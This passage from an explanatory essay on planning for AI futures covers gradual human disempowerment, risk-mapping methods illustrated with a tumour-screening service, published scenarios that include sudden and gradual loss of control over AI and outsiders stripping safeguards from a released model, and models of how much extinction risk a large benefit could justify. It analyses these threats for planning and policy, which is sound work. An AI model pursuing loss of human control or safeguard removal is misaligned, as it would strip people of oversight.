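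The argument that people couldn't recover depends on the escape rate. V-Dem found that independent courts, fair elections, united oppositions and mass protests helped bring about past U-turns. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken several of these. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not refuse, and a government with enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began. If they are right, the escape rate from the past century is too high an estimate for the next.

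Their evidence is strongest on how much influence people have had through work, and weaker on what comes next. Wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of the American economy for over a century, so the main process they describe had not shown up in that figure when they wrote. Each step that would follow a large fall in that share is plausible, but nobody has observed the whole sequence.

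Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would fight back. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedbacks that make matters worse and leave out conflict, organised opposition and people's ability to reflect on what is happening to them. He compares the situation to a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. People might likewise react to what they expect from AI long before it happens, through strikes, bans or new political movements. The path could then branch, reverse or change abruptly.

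Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without serious resistance would be historically unusual, but he overstates how much Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They explain why resistance might fail but don't estimate how often it would. Resistance also wouldn't necessarily lead to an escape, since a violent conflict over AI could leave people worse off or push governments to automate their armies sooner.

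Existing data could help test part of the disagreement. If governments that depend less on their citizens are harder to correct, declines in oil-rich countries should lead to U-turns less often than similar declines elsewhere. A clear difference would support Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism, while no difference would favour Jedlička. Oil states still need human police and soldiers, though, so even a clear result would only partly answer the question about AI.

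Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of the economy that goes to AI systems, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much of what people read and watch is machine-generated. The rule for raising the alarm also has to detect slow declines. Under V-Dem's rules, a score that fell by 0.009 every year would never register as a decline, although it would lose 0.18 in 20 years, well over the 0.10 that counts as substantial. Anyone watching for gradual disempowerment would therefore need to measure the total change from a fixed date, and to choose the signposts, the observable signs that call for a response, before the decline begins.

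## How are pathway and mechanism maps made and used?

To choose a signpost before a decline begins, analysts need some idea of the steps that would lead to it. They often map these steps, with boxes for events and arrows for causes. The same kind of map can show the steps to a benefit, though many published maps show only the steps to harms.

### Pathways and mechanisms

A pathway is an ordered chain of events leading from a present condition to an outcome. A mechanism is the causal process by which one event in the chain produces the next. Ross (2018) explained in *Causal Concepts in Biology* that biologists think of pathways as roads and of mechanisms as machines. For example, the body makes one hormone from cholesterol through a pathway with two intermediate substances, and it can't skip either or reverse their order. Describing a mechanism requires far more detail, such as the parts of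 the enzyme that performs one of the conversions and how those parts interact.

Ross added that the same pathway can have different mechanisms in different species, and that scientists can discover a pathway while knowing very little about its mechanisms. Some philosophers hold instead that a mechanism is just a causal pathway. Glennan (2025) replied to Ross's argument in *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*.

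Planners can use the distinction between pathway and mechanism whoever is right. Suppose the scan-reading software overlooks a tumour, the radiologist passes the scan, and doctors find the cancer a year later. The radiologist may have trusted the software too much, or may have had only ten seconds to look at the scan. Training might correct the excessive trust, but it would do little for a radiologist with too little time. A map that shows only the pathway would help managers decide where to act, but not what to do.

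### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers who assess the risks of nuclear plants use two kinds of tree. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. At each level, the analyst decides whether several causes have to occur together or whether any one of them is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities p and q,

P(both) = p × q

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

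Suppose a screening service misses a visible tumour only when the software and the radiologist both miss it. If the software misses 10% of such tumours, the radiologist misses 15%, and their misses are independent, the service misses 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of them. But a tumour that is hard for software to detect may be hard for people too. If the radiologist misses 60% of the tumours that the software misses, the service misses 6%, four times as many. A fault tree shows which failures have to coincide, but people using one can easily overlook a cause that those failures share.

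An event tree starts from one event and works forward, with a branch for each thing that could happen next. Engineers mostly use it for accidents, but it works just as well for benefits. Suppose the software marks 100 cancers that radiologists would have overlooked. Radiologists recall 80% of the women for more tests, clinics biopsy 90% of those in time, and earlier treatment improves the outcome for a quarter of the women biopsied in time.

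100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 18 women who benefit

Of the other 82 women, 20 drop out at recall and 8 at biopsy, and earlier treatment makes no difference for the remaining 54. On average, perfect recall would help 4.5 more women, and perfect biopsy services would help two more. No choice open to the service would have changed the outcome for the 54, so they are not missed benefits. An advocate who counted all 100 women as saved would be claiming more than five times the real benefit.

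Both trees run in one direction. They can't easily represent a backlog that makes staff resign and then grows because they have gone.

### Bow-ties and loops

A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at a central event, such as "a radiologist clears a scan that shows a tumour". The left side shows causes, including a wrong result from the software, a tired reader and a blurred image. The right side shows consequences, such as that the cancer may grow until the next screening, or the woman may ignore a lump because she has just had a clear result.

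The analyst then draws barriers across the lines. Rest breaks and image checks could prevent the central event, while a letter urging women to report new symptoms could limit the damage afterwards. People with no training in risk analysis can read the diagram and notice a cause with no barrier in front of it. They are less likely to notice barriers that would fail together. If one overworked radiologist checks the images, runs the tests and audits old scans, the diagram shows three barriers that all depend on the same person.

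Bow-ties usually leave out benefits, but a team could draw a second one around an opportunity, such as "the software marks a tumour that radiologists would have overlooked". The left side would show the conditions that make this likely, and the right side the recall, biopsy and treatment that turn it into better health. The team could then compare the two diagrams and look for any barrier against the harm that would also obstruct the benefit.

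A causal loop diagram is better for processes that feed back on themselves. An arrow has a plus sign if the cause and the effect move in the same direction, and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. The failing department from the earlier example looks like this:

backlog → (+) overwork → (+) resignations → (−) number of radiologists → (−) backlog

A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, so any change in it leads to more change in the same direction. A loop with an odd number is balancing, so it counteracts the change. This loop has two minus signs, so it can reinforce either slippage, when a growing backlog drives staff out, or escape, when a shrinking backlog helps to keep them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment consists largely of reinforcing loops, and Jedlička objected that they had left out the balancing ones.

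The diagram doesn't show how strong or fast each effect is. Overtime reduces a backlog within days, but it also adds to overwork, which may lead to resignations months later. Both loops would be on the diagram, but the analyst would need numbers to work out which one dominates.

### Plans that switch at a threshold

None of these diagrams contains a plan for what to do over time. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for making one when the future is deeply uncertain. Planners form a long-term vision, commit only to short-term actions, and set up a framework to guide later ones.

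The method grew out of Dutch flood planning. In 2006 the Netherlands adopted new national climate scenarios, and officials had to revise strategies built on the old ones. Planners wanted to depend less on any set of scenarios, so they began by asking how much change a policy could withstand before it stopped meeting its objective. They called that condition an "adaptation tipping point". Unlike the tipping points in coral reefs or solar power, it doesn't require self-reinforcing change. Scenarios are still useful for estimating when the policy will fail.

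Planners who follow the method take these steps:

1. They describe the situation, set measurable targets and list the main uncertainties.
2. They work out the conditions under which present policy would miss the targets, and look for developments that could help to meet them.
3. They list further actions and the conditions under which each of those would fail.
4. They draw the possible sequences, often as a metro map, where each line is an action and each interchange is a chance to switch to another. They then compare the costs and benefits of the routes.
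5. They choose the first actions, protect the later options they may need, and pick signposts with trigger values.
6. They carry out the first actions, watch the signposts and switch when a trigger is reached.

A teaching example uses the Waas, an invented river based on Dutch data. Over 25 years, low water stopped boats from using the river on an average of 29 days a year, or about 8% of the time. The target is less than 2%, or about seven days a year, and a policy might count as failed if the river missed the target for several years in a row. The present arrangement therefore fails even before any climate change. The planners use three Dutch climate scenarios to explore how the river might change up to 2100.

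The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the Netherlands' flood protection and water supply, adopted the method and helped develop it. Its chair said in 2010 that the programme wanted to keep options open and avoid "lock-in". British planners applied similar ideas in a study of the Thames Estuary.

A trigger has to come before the failure, with enough time left to build the replacement. If conditions change at a steady rate,

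trigger level = failure level − rate of change × time needed to respond

Suppose a dyke can cope with a one-metre rise in sea level, and the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year. If replacing the dyke takes 30 years, work has to start when the rise reaches 70 centimetres. ClimateChangePost reports that the Dutch took about half a century to complete the dykes, barriers and dams they began after a flood disaster. A 50-year project would have to start at 50 centimetres. If the sea rose by 2 centimetres a year, the same project would have to start immediately.

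Some technologies change by doubling, which makes early triggers much harder to set.

trigger level = failure level ÷ 2^(time needed to respond ÷ doubling time)

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, cites figures on the software tasks that leading AI models can complete in about half of attempts. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take a person, rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. If a government wanted a law in place before models could do a 40-hour task, and passing the law took two years, task length would double eight times in the meantime at that rate. Drafting would have to begin when models could do tasks of only about nine minutes, which few legislators would see as a reason to act. The figures also reflect a success rate of about half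 on particular tasks, and models may not be equally capable in ordinary work.

A signpost has to be reliable as well as early. Severe floods are rare and give little information about a trend, though planners might naturally choose them as signposts because they want to avoid them. Later work on the Dutch method found that other measures could give better signals, even if they were unconnected to an official target. Interval cancers, the obvious measure of failure for the screening service, take months or years to appear, so managers would do better to watch something that changes sooner, such as how often radiologists recall women for more tests.

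*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) examined prominent AI governance frameworks and found that they allowed for change but did not specify what information should trigger it. If a rule only requires officials to review a policy every two years, they could hold every review on time without knowing what findings should make them change the policy. The order of decisions also matters. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early interventions can put AI systems on a course that is hard to correct with later regulation.

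### Six pathways for the scan-reading service

The table below is an invented map for the screening service. It has two pathways to harm, two to missed benefit, one slippage and one escape.

| Pathway | Mechanism | Signpost | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm:** the software overlooks a tumour, the radiologist clears the scan, and the cancer grows | People search less carefully after seeing a clear result | Radiologists miss more tumours in test scans that the software has wrongly cleared | Have a second radiologist read every scan |
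| **Harm:** the software marks harmless spots, radiologists recall more women, and some have needless biopsies | Radiologists are afraid to dismiss a written alert | Recalls rise but the number of cancers found does not | Set the software to mark only stronger signs of cancer |
| **Missed benefit:** the software finds a small cancer, the woman waits weeks for a biopsy, and treatment starts no earlier | Extra recalls fill the biopsy clinic | The wait between recall and biopsy gets longer | Add biopsy appointments before the software goes live |
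| **Missed benefit:** the committee waits for better evidence, nobody collects any, and the same choice returns next year | Each service expects another to run the trial | The committee postpones the decision twice with no study under way | Set a date for the decision and pay for a pilot |
| **Slippage:** radiologists read fewer scans unaided, their skill fades, and nobody notices when a new scanner makes the software less accurate | Skill declines without practice | Radiologists' unaided scores on a fixed set of old scans fall | Have each radiologist read a tenth of their scans without the software |
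| **Escape:** the software takes over part of the reading, the backlog shrinks, fewer staff resign, and the backlog shrinks further | The backlog loop runs in reverse | The backlog and the resignation rate both fall for three months | Start with the departments that have the longest backlogs, and keep their staff posts |

Having a second radiologist read every scan is probably the safest response to the first harm in the table, but it would also close off the escape by using up the hours that were supposed to clear the backlog. If the service screens 3,000 women a month and each reading takes a minute, the second readings would take 50 hours a month. Rereading a random tenth of scans would take only five hours. It would help managers discover if radiologists were relying too much on the software, but it wouldn't protect the women whose scans weren't reread. The service could instead reserve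 second readings for the scans that the software rates as least certain, but this wouldn't protect against errors in scans it rates as certain.

The alert setting involves a similar choice, because a stricter setting means fewer needless biopsies but may hide faint signs of real cancers. A harm-only map would include the stricter setting as a barrier to needless biopsies but leave out the cancers it might miss.

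Each signpost also needs a numerical trigger. Suppose radiologists normally recall 4% of women, or 120 a month. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11. Chance alone would set off a trigger at 135 recalls about once a year, and a trigger at 150 less than once a decade. If the true rate rose to 5%, the lower trigger would catch the change in the first month about nine times in ten, and the higher one only about half the time. Since checking a false alarm takes a few hours and an undetected fault leads to needless biopsies every month, the lower trigger is probably better.

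### Recent maps of AI's future

Researchers and policy groups have published several maps of how AI might develop, and these vary in how well they cover benefits. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) contains flowcharts for six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states. Each has a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons, these are a model with dangerous abilities, the release of a harmful agent, and mass injury and death.

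Chin also classified each danger along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from one AI system or several interacting ones. These distinctions help in choosing a response. For example, checks on customers might stop a deliberate attack but would do little about a gradual loss of control that nobody intended.

The flowcharts cover only harms, though Chin recognises that many of the hazards also have good uses. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon could also help medical researchers. In the chart for gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that performs many tasks well, which most people would want. Chin therefore looks for safeguards further along the pathway, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. A two-sided map would add a second branch from the same hazard, leading to benefits such as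 new medicines or cheaper services, so that planners could check which safeguards preserve those benefits.

The evidence behind the charts is uneven. The biological pathway draws on research into the steps an attacker would need to take, while the chart for sudden loss of control follows a fictional story. Chin acknowledged that each chart represents only one scenario and that none includes probabilities.

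*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written at the Centre for Future Generations, a European policy group. The team began with 25 factors, such as whether AI can automate AI research, that could change important decisions, and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions. The answers can combine in 512 (2⁹) ways. The team discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with feedback from 20 experts. It invited nobody with direct ties to industry.

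Several of the scenarios have more than one ending. In "The Plateau", progress slows and a leading company gambles on one very large training run. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, but cheap and useful AI spreads widely and people have time to adapt. If it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. Outsiders remove its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking. Technical success therefore leads to the worse ending, which a simple scale from weak to strong AI would not show.

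The good ending is less detailed than the bad one, covering mid-2027 to early 2029 as a single period, while the bad ending has five dated stages. So a reader could more easily pick out signposts for the hacking wave, such as the day outsiders break the safeguards, than for the spread of useful AI.

The Centre for Future Generations also deliberately excluded futures in which people can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It explains that it wanted a manageable number of scenarios and thought misuse more relevant to policy, not that it considered these futures unlikely. But a government deciding whether to restrict such models needs these futures included, because they contain much of what a restriction would give up.

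The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, took the opposite approach in its two "AI Pathways". It interviewed experts and revised the drafts over several rounds of feedback, and each pathway has 13 named contributors. Both pathways describe directions that people often mention but seldom set out in practical detail. In "Tool AI", people get many of the benefits expected from human-level AI by using powerful systems that assist them and have little ability to act on their own. In "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many groups develop technologies that help people cooperate and protect themselves.

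The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* describes the project as exploring positive futures. The scenarios include tensions and trade-offs but focus on how the benefits could arrive. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism and stress-testing, not as predictions. The most important test is whether the necessary conditions would hold. For example, a country might choose tools with limited independence and then face competitors that chose more independent ones.

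A later European scenario is about missed benefit and leaves out most other dangers. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, it follows a fictional Brussels official who can't persuade her bosses to take AI seriously. In the scenario, the United States rations Europe's access to computing power, American firms buy European carmakers, and Europe gets the job losses but not the profits. Its writers acknowledged the risks of biological weapons and loss of control, but chose to write only about European sovereignty. Someone who read only this scenario might support building data centres as fast as possible, while someone who read only Chin's charts might want to stop building them.

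The British scenarios come closest to covering both sides. The Government Office for Science aimed to explore risks and opportunities in each of five futures, and noted that one future could turn into another. That allows for slippage and escape, although the scenarios mainly describe where things stand by 2030. They assume no new action by the British government, so that departments can test their policies against them.

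### How a good map can still mislead

A detailed story feels more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less probable. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities, although a suspension for any reason must be at least as likely as an invasion followed by a suspension. The invasion supplied a mechanism, which made the outcome easier to imagine.

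The Centre for Future Generations and British scenarios include no likelihoods. Leaving them out avoids false precision, but readers can still supply their own. Someone who sees five scenarios of similar length may treat them as about equally likely, or remember the most vivid one.

Adding probabilities to a map brings other problems. *Map of AI Futures* is an interactive flowchart in which readers enter a probability for each step and get the resulting chances of good, ambiguous and existentially bad outcomes. The result depends heavily on how many steps the author divides the story into. If a reader gives every step a probability of 0.8, a ten-step pathway has a probability of about 11%, while the same story told in three steps has a probability of about 51%.

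Long chains also make an outcome look unlikely if the map leaves out other routes to it. If three independent pathways each have an 11% chance of producing the outcome, the chance that at least one of them does is about 30%. This applies to benefits as well as harms, so someone who mapped only one long route to a cure could easily underestimate the chance of finding a cure.

Missing branches are hard to notice because a finished map looks complete. The map for the screening service has no pathway in which women stop coming because they don't want a computer to read their scans. That could cancel the benefit even if the software works correctly. An engineer might never think of this pathway but patients probably would, which is a good reason to include them when drawing the map.

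AI maps also go out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science made its first set of scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, and published it in April 2025. By June 2026 it had replaced the set and entirely rewritten the evidence behind it. It kept nearly the same list of uncertainties, however, which suggests that a map's uncertainties can stay relevant after its evidence is out of date. The Centre for Future Generations stopped adding new material to its scenarios in April 2025 and warned that even one or two months could substantially change the outlook. In one of them, "The Plateau", progress has largely stalled by late 2026. The evidence in the British report of June 2026 suggested otherwise, though the Centre had also written scenarios with faster progress.

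A planner can reduce this problem by marking a map with conditions instead of dates. A trigger such as "when models can do a week's work unaided" remains usable whether that happens in 2027 or 2035.

### Do maps improve forecasts or decisions?

There is little direct evidence that scenarios improve decisions. The office that wrote the British scenarios says they are in regular demand across government, but that doesn't show that departments made better choices. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, found that working through detailed scenarios could make their judgement worse. Many experts raised the probability of each possibility as they imagined it, until the probabilities added up to more than 100%.

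This is a reason to be careful about using scenarios to estimate probabilities. It matters less to someone looking for weak points in a plan, who doesn't need precise probabilities. Researchers could judge forecasts by their accuracy, but to judge plans they would have to compare organisations with and without a map. Maynard's Planner hasn't been tested this way yet either.

As a step towards testing forecasts, Foresight worked with Metaculus, a website where people predict events and can later check how well they did, to turn milestones in the two pathways into forecasting questions. The questions give each milestone a date and a probability, so readers can see whether the world is following the pathway. The $5,000 prize was for the best comments, so it rewarded good arguments more than accurate forecasts.

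Aldred's *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* describes a separate project with the same name, which linked four scenarios for 2030 to forecasts of the effects of different policies. These forecasts are closer to what a decision-maker needs, but they are harder to check because they again depend on a counterfactual.

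## How much danger is worth accepting for a very large benefit?

Even a perfect forecast of an AI policy's effects would not settle how much danger its benefits could justify. The extreme case is a technology that might cure most diseases but might also kill everyone. In philosophers' and economists' simple models of this case, the highest acceptable chance of human extinction ranges from almost nothing to almost 100%, depending mostly on whose lives the modelers count and how they value extra wealth and extra years of life.

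### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives people forgo by settling space later than they could. He used rough figures for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

- It contains about 10¹³ stars.
- Computers powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
- Simulating one human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second.

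10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ lives at a time

If each life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹ a second. Many people doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, so he also estimated the loss for biological humans only. With 10¹⁰ people around each star, every second of delay still loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Suppose a settled supercluster produces value v each year for T years. A delay of d years loses v × d. Lowering the risk of never getting there by an amount Δ gains Δ × v × T. The two are equal when

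d = Δ × T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point (Δ = 0.01) is worth a delay of up to 10 million years, and a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than one in a billion.

Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument still has to work out whether a particular delay would lower the risk, because the formula doesn't show that. On this view, a pause that raised the chance of nuclear war by one in a million would be a terrible mistake, and nobody can predict the effects of a pause that precisely.

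The conclusion also depends on counting lives in the distant future as much as present ones. Bostrom thought it could still hold with some discounting, but a constant rate of 1% a year makes the whole future worth about 100 years of full value. Reducing risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million.

Bostrom's main argument was for utilitarians who want as much well-being as possible, including that of people who don't exist yet. A "person-affecting" view gives priority to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction would be bad because it would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he compared with the toll of poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of them would live long enough to benefit from advanced technology. They could therefore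 lose an enormous amount if they died of old age before it arrived, so speed would matter as well as safety.

### How quickly does extra wealth lose its value?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones compared a less distant benefit, faster economic growth, with the risk that AI kills everyone. He published the work in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

An extra $1,000 means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists describe how quickly money loses its value with a number, γ (gamma). Let c be a person's yearly consumption as a multiple of today's American average, about $40,000. Jones's well-being formulas for two values of γ are

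γ = 1: u = 6 + ln c

γ = 2: u = 7 − 1/c

Death is assigned a value of zero. Both formulas give 6 for today's average American because Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their annual consumption.

| Consumption | Well-being if γ = 1 | Well-being if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 10 times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 55 times as much | 10 | 6.98 |
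| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

If γ is 2, even infinite wealth makes life only a sixth better. Someone who would otherwise stay at today's level of wealth should accept at most a 14% chance of death to get it. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver part of the gain anyway, which reduces the acceptable risk to about 7%.

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a chance δ of extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

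δ × v(c) ≤ 10%

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For today's average American v(c) is 6. If δ is 1%, the risk costs 6% of a year's consumption and the growth adds 10%, so it is worth starting. As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable to them relative to further growth, and they should stop when v(c) reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached 33%. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57% and the chance of extinction is 4%. If δ is 2%, the risk costs 12% from the start, and nobody with average consumption should begin.

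Jones wrote that he had made up both values of δ. The model is useful mainly for showing how sharply the answer changes between two yearly risks that no expert could reliably tell apart.

It also suggests that rich and poor people could disagree even if they share a forecast. With γ at 2, a person on half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their consumption. For them, a 2% yearly risk is as bad as losing 5% of a year's consumption, so they should accept the AI that the average American should refuse.

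### Longer lives change the answer

Jones's fuller model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when people adopt the AI. It has two versions of success: 10% growth, and a "singularity" that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. AI might also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

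| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. Jones explained that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how many years people live, whereas extra consumption soon adds little value. With γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26% even if AI didn't speed up economic growth. Anyone using this model therefore needs good evidence about AI's effect on medicine more than on the economy.

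Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if lives don't get longer, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. But if lives do get longer, it can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations would benefit too. The figure is this high partly because of the assumption that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. Jones also gave a simpler example with a fixed number of births, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

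Both results assume that people who refuse the AI never get longer lives any other way. If ordinary medicine would provide them a century later, AI would add only a century of longer lives, and someone who cares about the distant future shouldn't risk all of it for that. The argument then becomes much closer to the one in *Astronomical Waste*.

Jones left out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported that the code had been finding a locally best answer instead of the best overall, and that with the corrected code a pause is the best choice in some cases. Jones has since written a paper about how much to spend on reducing the risk, which is listed in the slides of Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

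### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom returns to the person-affecting view more than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*. He asks when people now alive would want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He compares their situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease who might die in a dangerous operation but will soon die without it, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

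His simplest calculation compares never launching with launching now. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

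That comparison makes waiting impossible, so Bostrom then allowed people to delay while researchers make the AI safer. Let P be the risk at a given moment, k the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ today's yearly death rate, and m₁ the death rate after a successful launch. In his model it pays to keep waiting as long as

k × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The left side is the extinction risk that another year's research removes. On the right is the share of people who die during the year and would have survived a launch, less a small allowance for the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays for different starting risks:

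| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

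(The falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%.)

The longest delays are justified when safety research makes fairly slow progress. Fast progress soon removes the reason to wait, and if there is no progress, people die during the delay without AI becoming any safer.

The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 remaining years of life but puts too many deaths in the early years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If the death rate started at that level and a 20% risk fell by 10% a year, it would be worth waiting several years instead of eight months.

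Bostrom also tested what happens if people value each year 3% less than the one before. Centuries of extra life then lose most of their value, and an unchanging 50% risk is no longer worth taking. Many people would also refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. To allow for this, he made extra years gradually less valuable, using a γ of 0.26 from health economics. With this adjustment alone, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times, and the highest acceptable risk in the simplest calculation falls only from 97% to 93%. This γ measures how fast extra years lose value, while Jones's measures how fast extra consumption does, so the two aren't directly comparable.

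### Fast at first, then a pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the actual system to study, then slow down as they run out of easy improvements. In one of his scenarios, the system is ready today, and the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and then at 5% or less. With 3% discounting and a better quality of life after launch, the best delay is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

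After 1.3 years, a starting risk of 20% that the technology kills everyone has fallen to about 10%. People who follow this schedule would still launch at that point, because further research would reduce the risk too slowly to make up for the deaths during the delay.

In the model, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and pause just before launch, because most of the safety gains come near the end. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarised the paper as saying that a late pause might make sense but would be risky. The plan requires companies to stop when they are closest to a very valuable product and fear that a rival will launch first. If they couldn't stop then, hurrying through the earlier stage would only have reduced the time for safety research.

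Safety tests can work better than a fixed delay. Bostrom modelled tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, and let the results determine the launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowered the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortened the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because people could launch early when the results were good. But tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

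Bostrom warned that the calculations don't amount to a policy, and he left an analysis that includes future generations for later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. The 97% figure therefore follows from one moral view and a set of medical assumptions, and isn't his overall judgement of how much risk is acceptable.

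### What if most value is lost through mediocre futures?

Bostrom and Jones mainly compare a good future with extinction. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, thinks the difference between a good future and the best possible one may matter more. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, describes the expected value of the future as

value = S × F

S is the chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. F is how good the future is if we survive, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. In his example, S is 80% and F is 10%, which are close to his own views.

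| | Calculation | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.8 × 0.1 | 8% | |
| Survival is certain | 1 × 0.1 | 10% | 2 points |
| Any future we survive to see is the best possible | 0.8 × 1 | 80% | 72 points |

Suppose the chance of survival (S) is 80%, and the future would achieve 10% of its potential value if we survive (F). Raising F to 100% would then add 36 times as much expected value as making survival certain. Raising F to only 12.5% would add two percentage points, the same as making survival certain. If S were 99% and F were 1%, raising F to 100% would add 9,801 times as much as making survival certain.

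The general formula for the ratio is

S × (1 − F) ÷ [F × (1 − S)]

It equals 1 when S and F are equal, so the argument depends on survival being more likely than a near-best future. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites several estimates of the risk this century, including a 1% chance of extinction from a survey of superforecasters and a 16% total existential risk from the philosopher Toby Ord. MacAskill concedes there that his argument fails for someone who thinks doom is very likely. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) add that survival would matter more if near-best futures were easy to reach, but they argue that such futures are hard to reach.

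MacAskill also argues that far fewer people work on the quality of the long-term future than on survival, because nearly everyone already wants to survive. He estimates that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. But few would pay much to stop people thousands of years from now from making a subtle moral mistake.

The 36-to-1 ratio compares the sizes of two problems, not how much work on them could achieve. MacAskill calls this the weakest part of the argument and says only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. Nobody knows of a choice that would lead to the best possible future, so most of the 72 points don't yet count as missed benefits. A law that prevented a small group from using AI to seize power would be a more definite example, and an analyst could try to estimate how much it would raise F.

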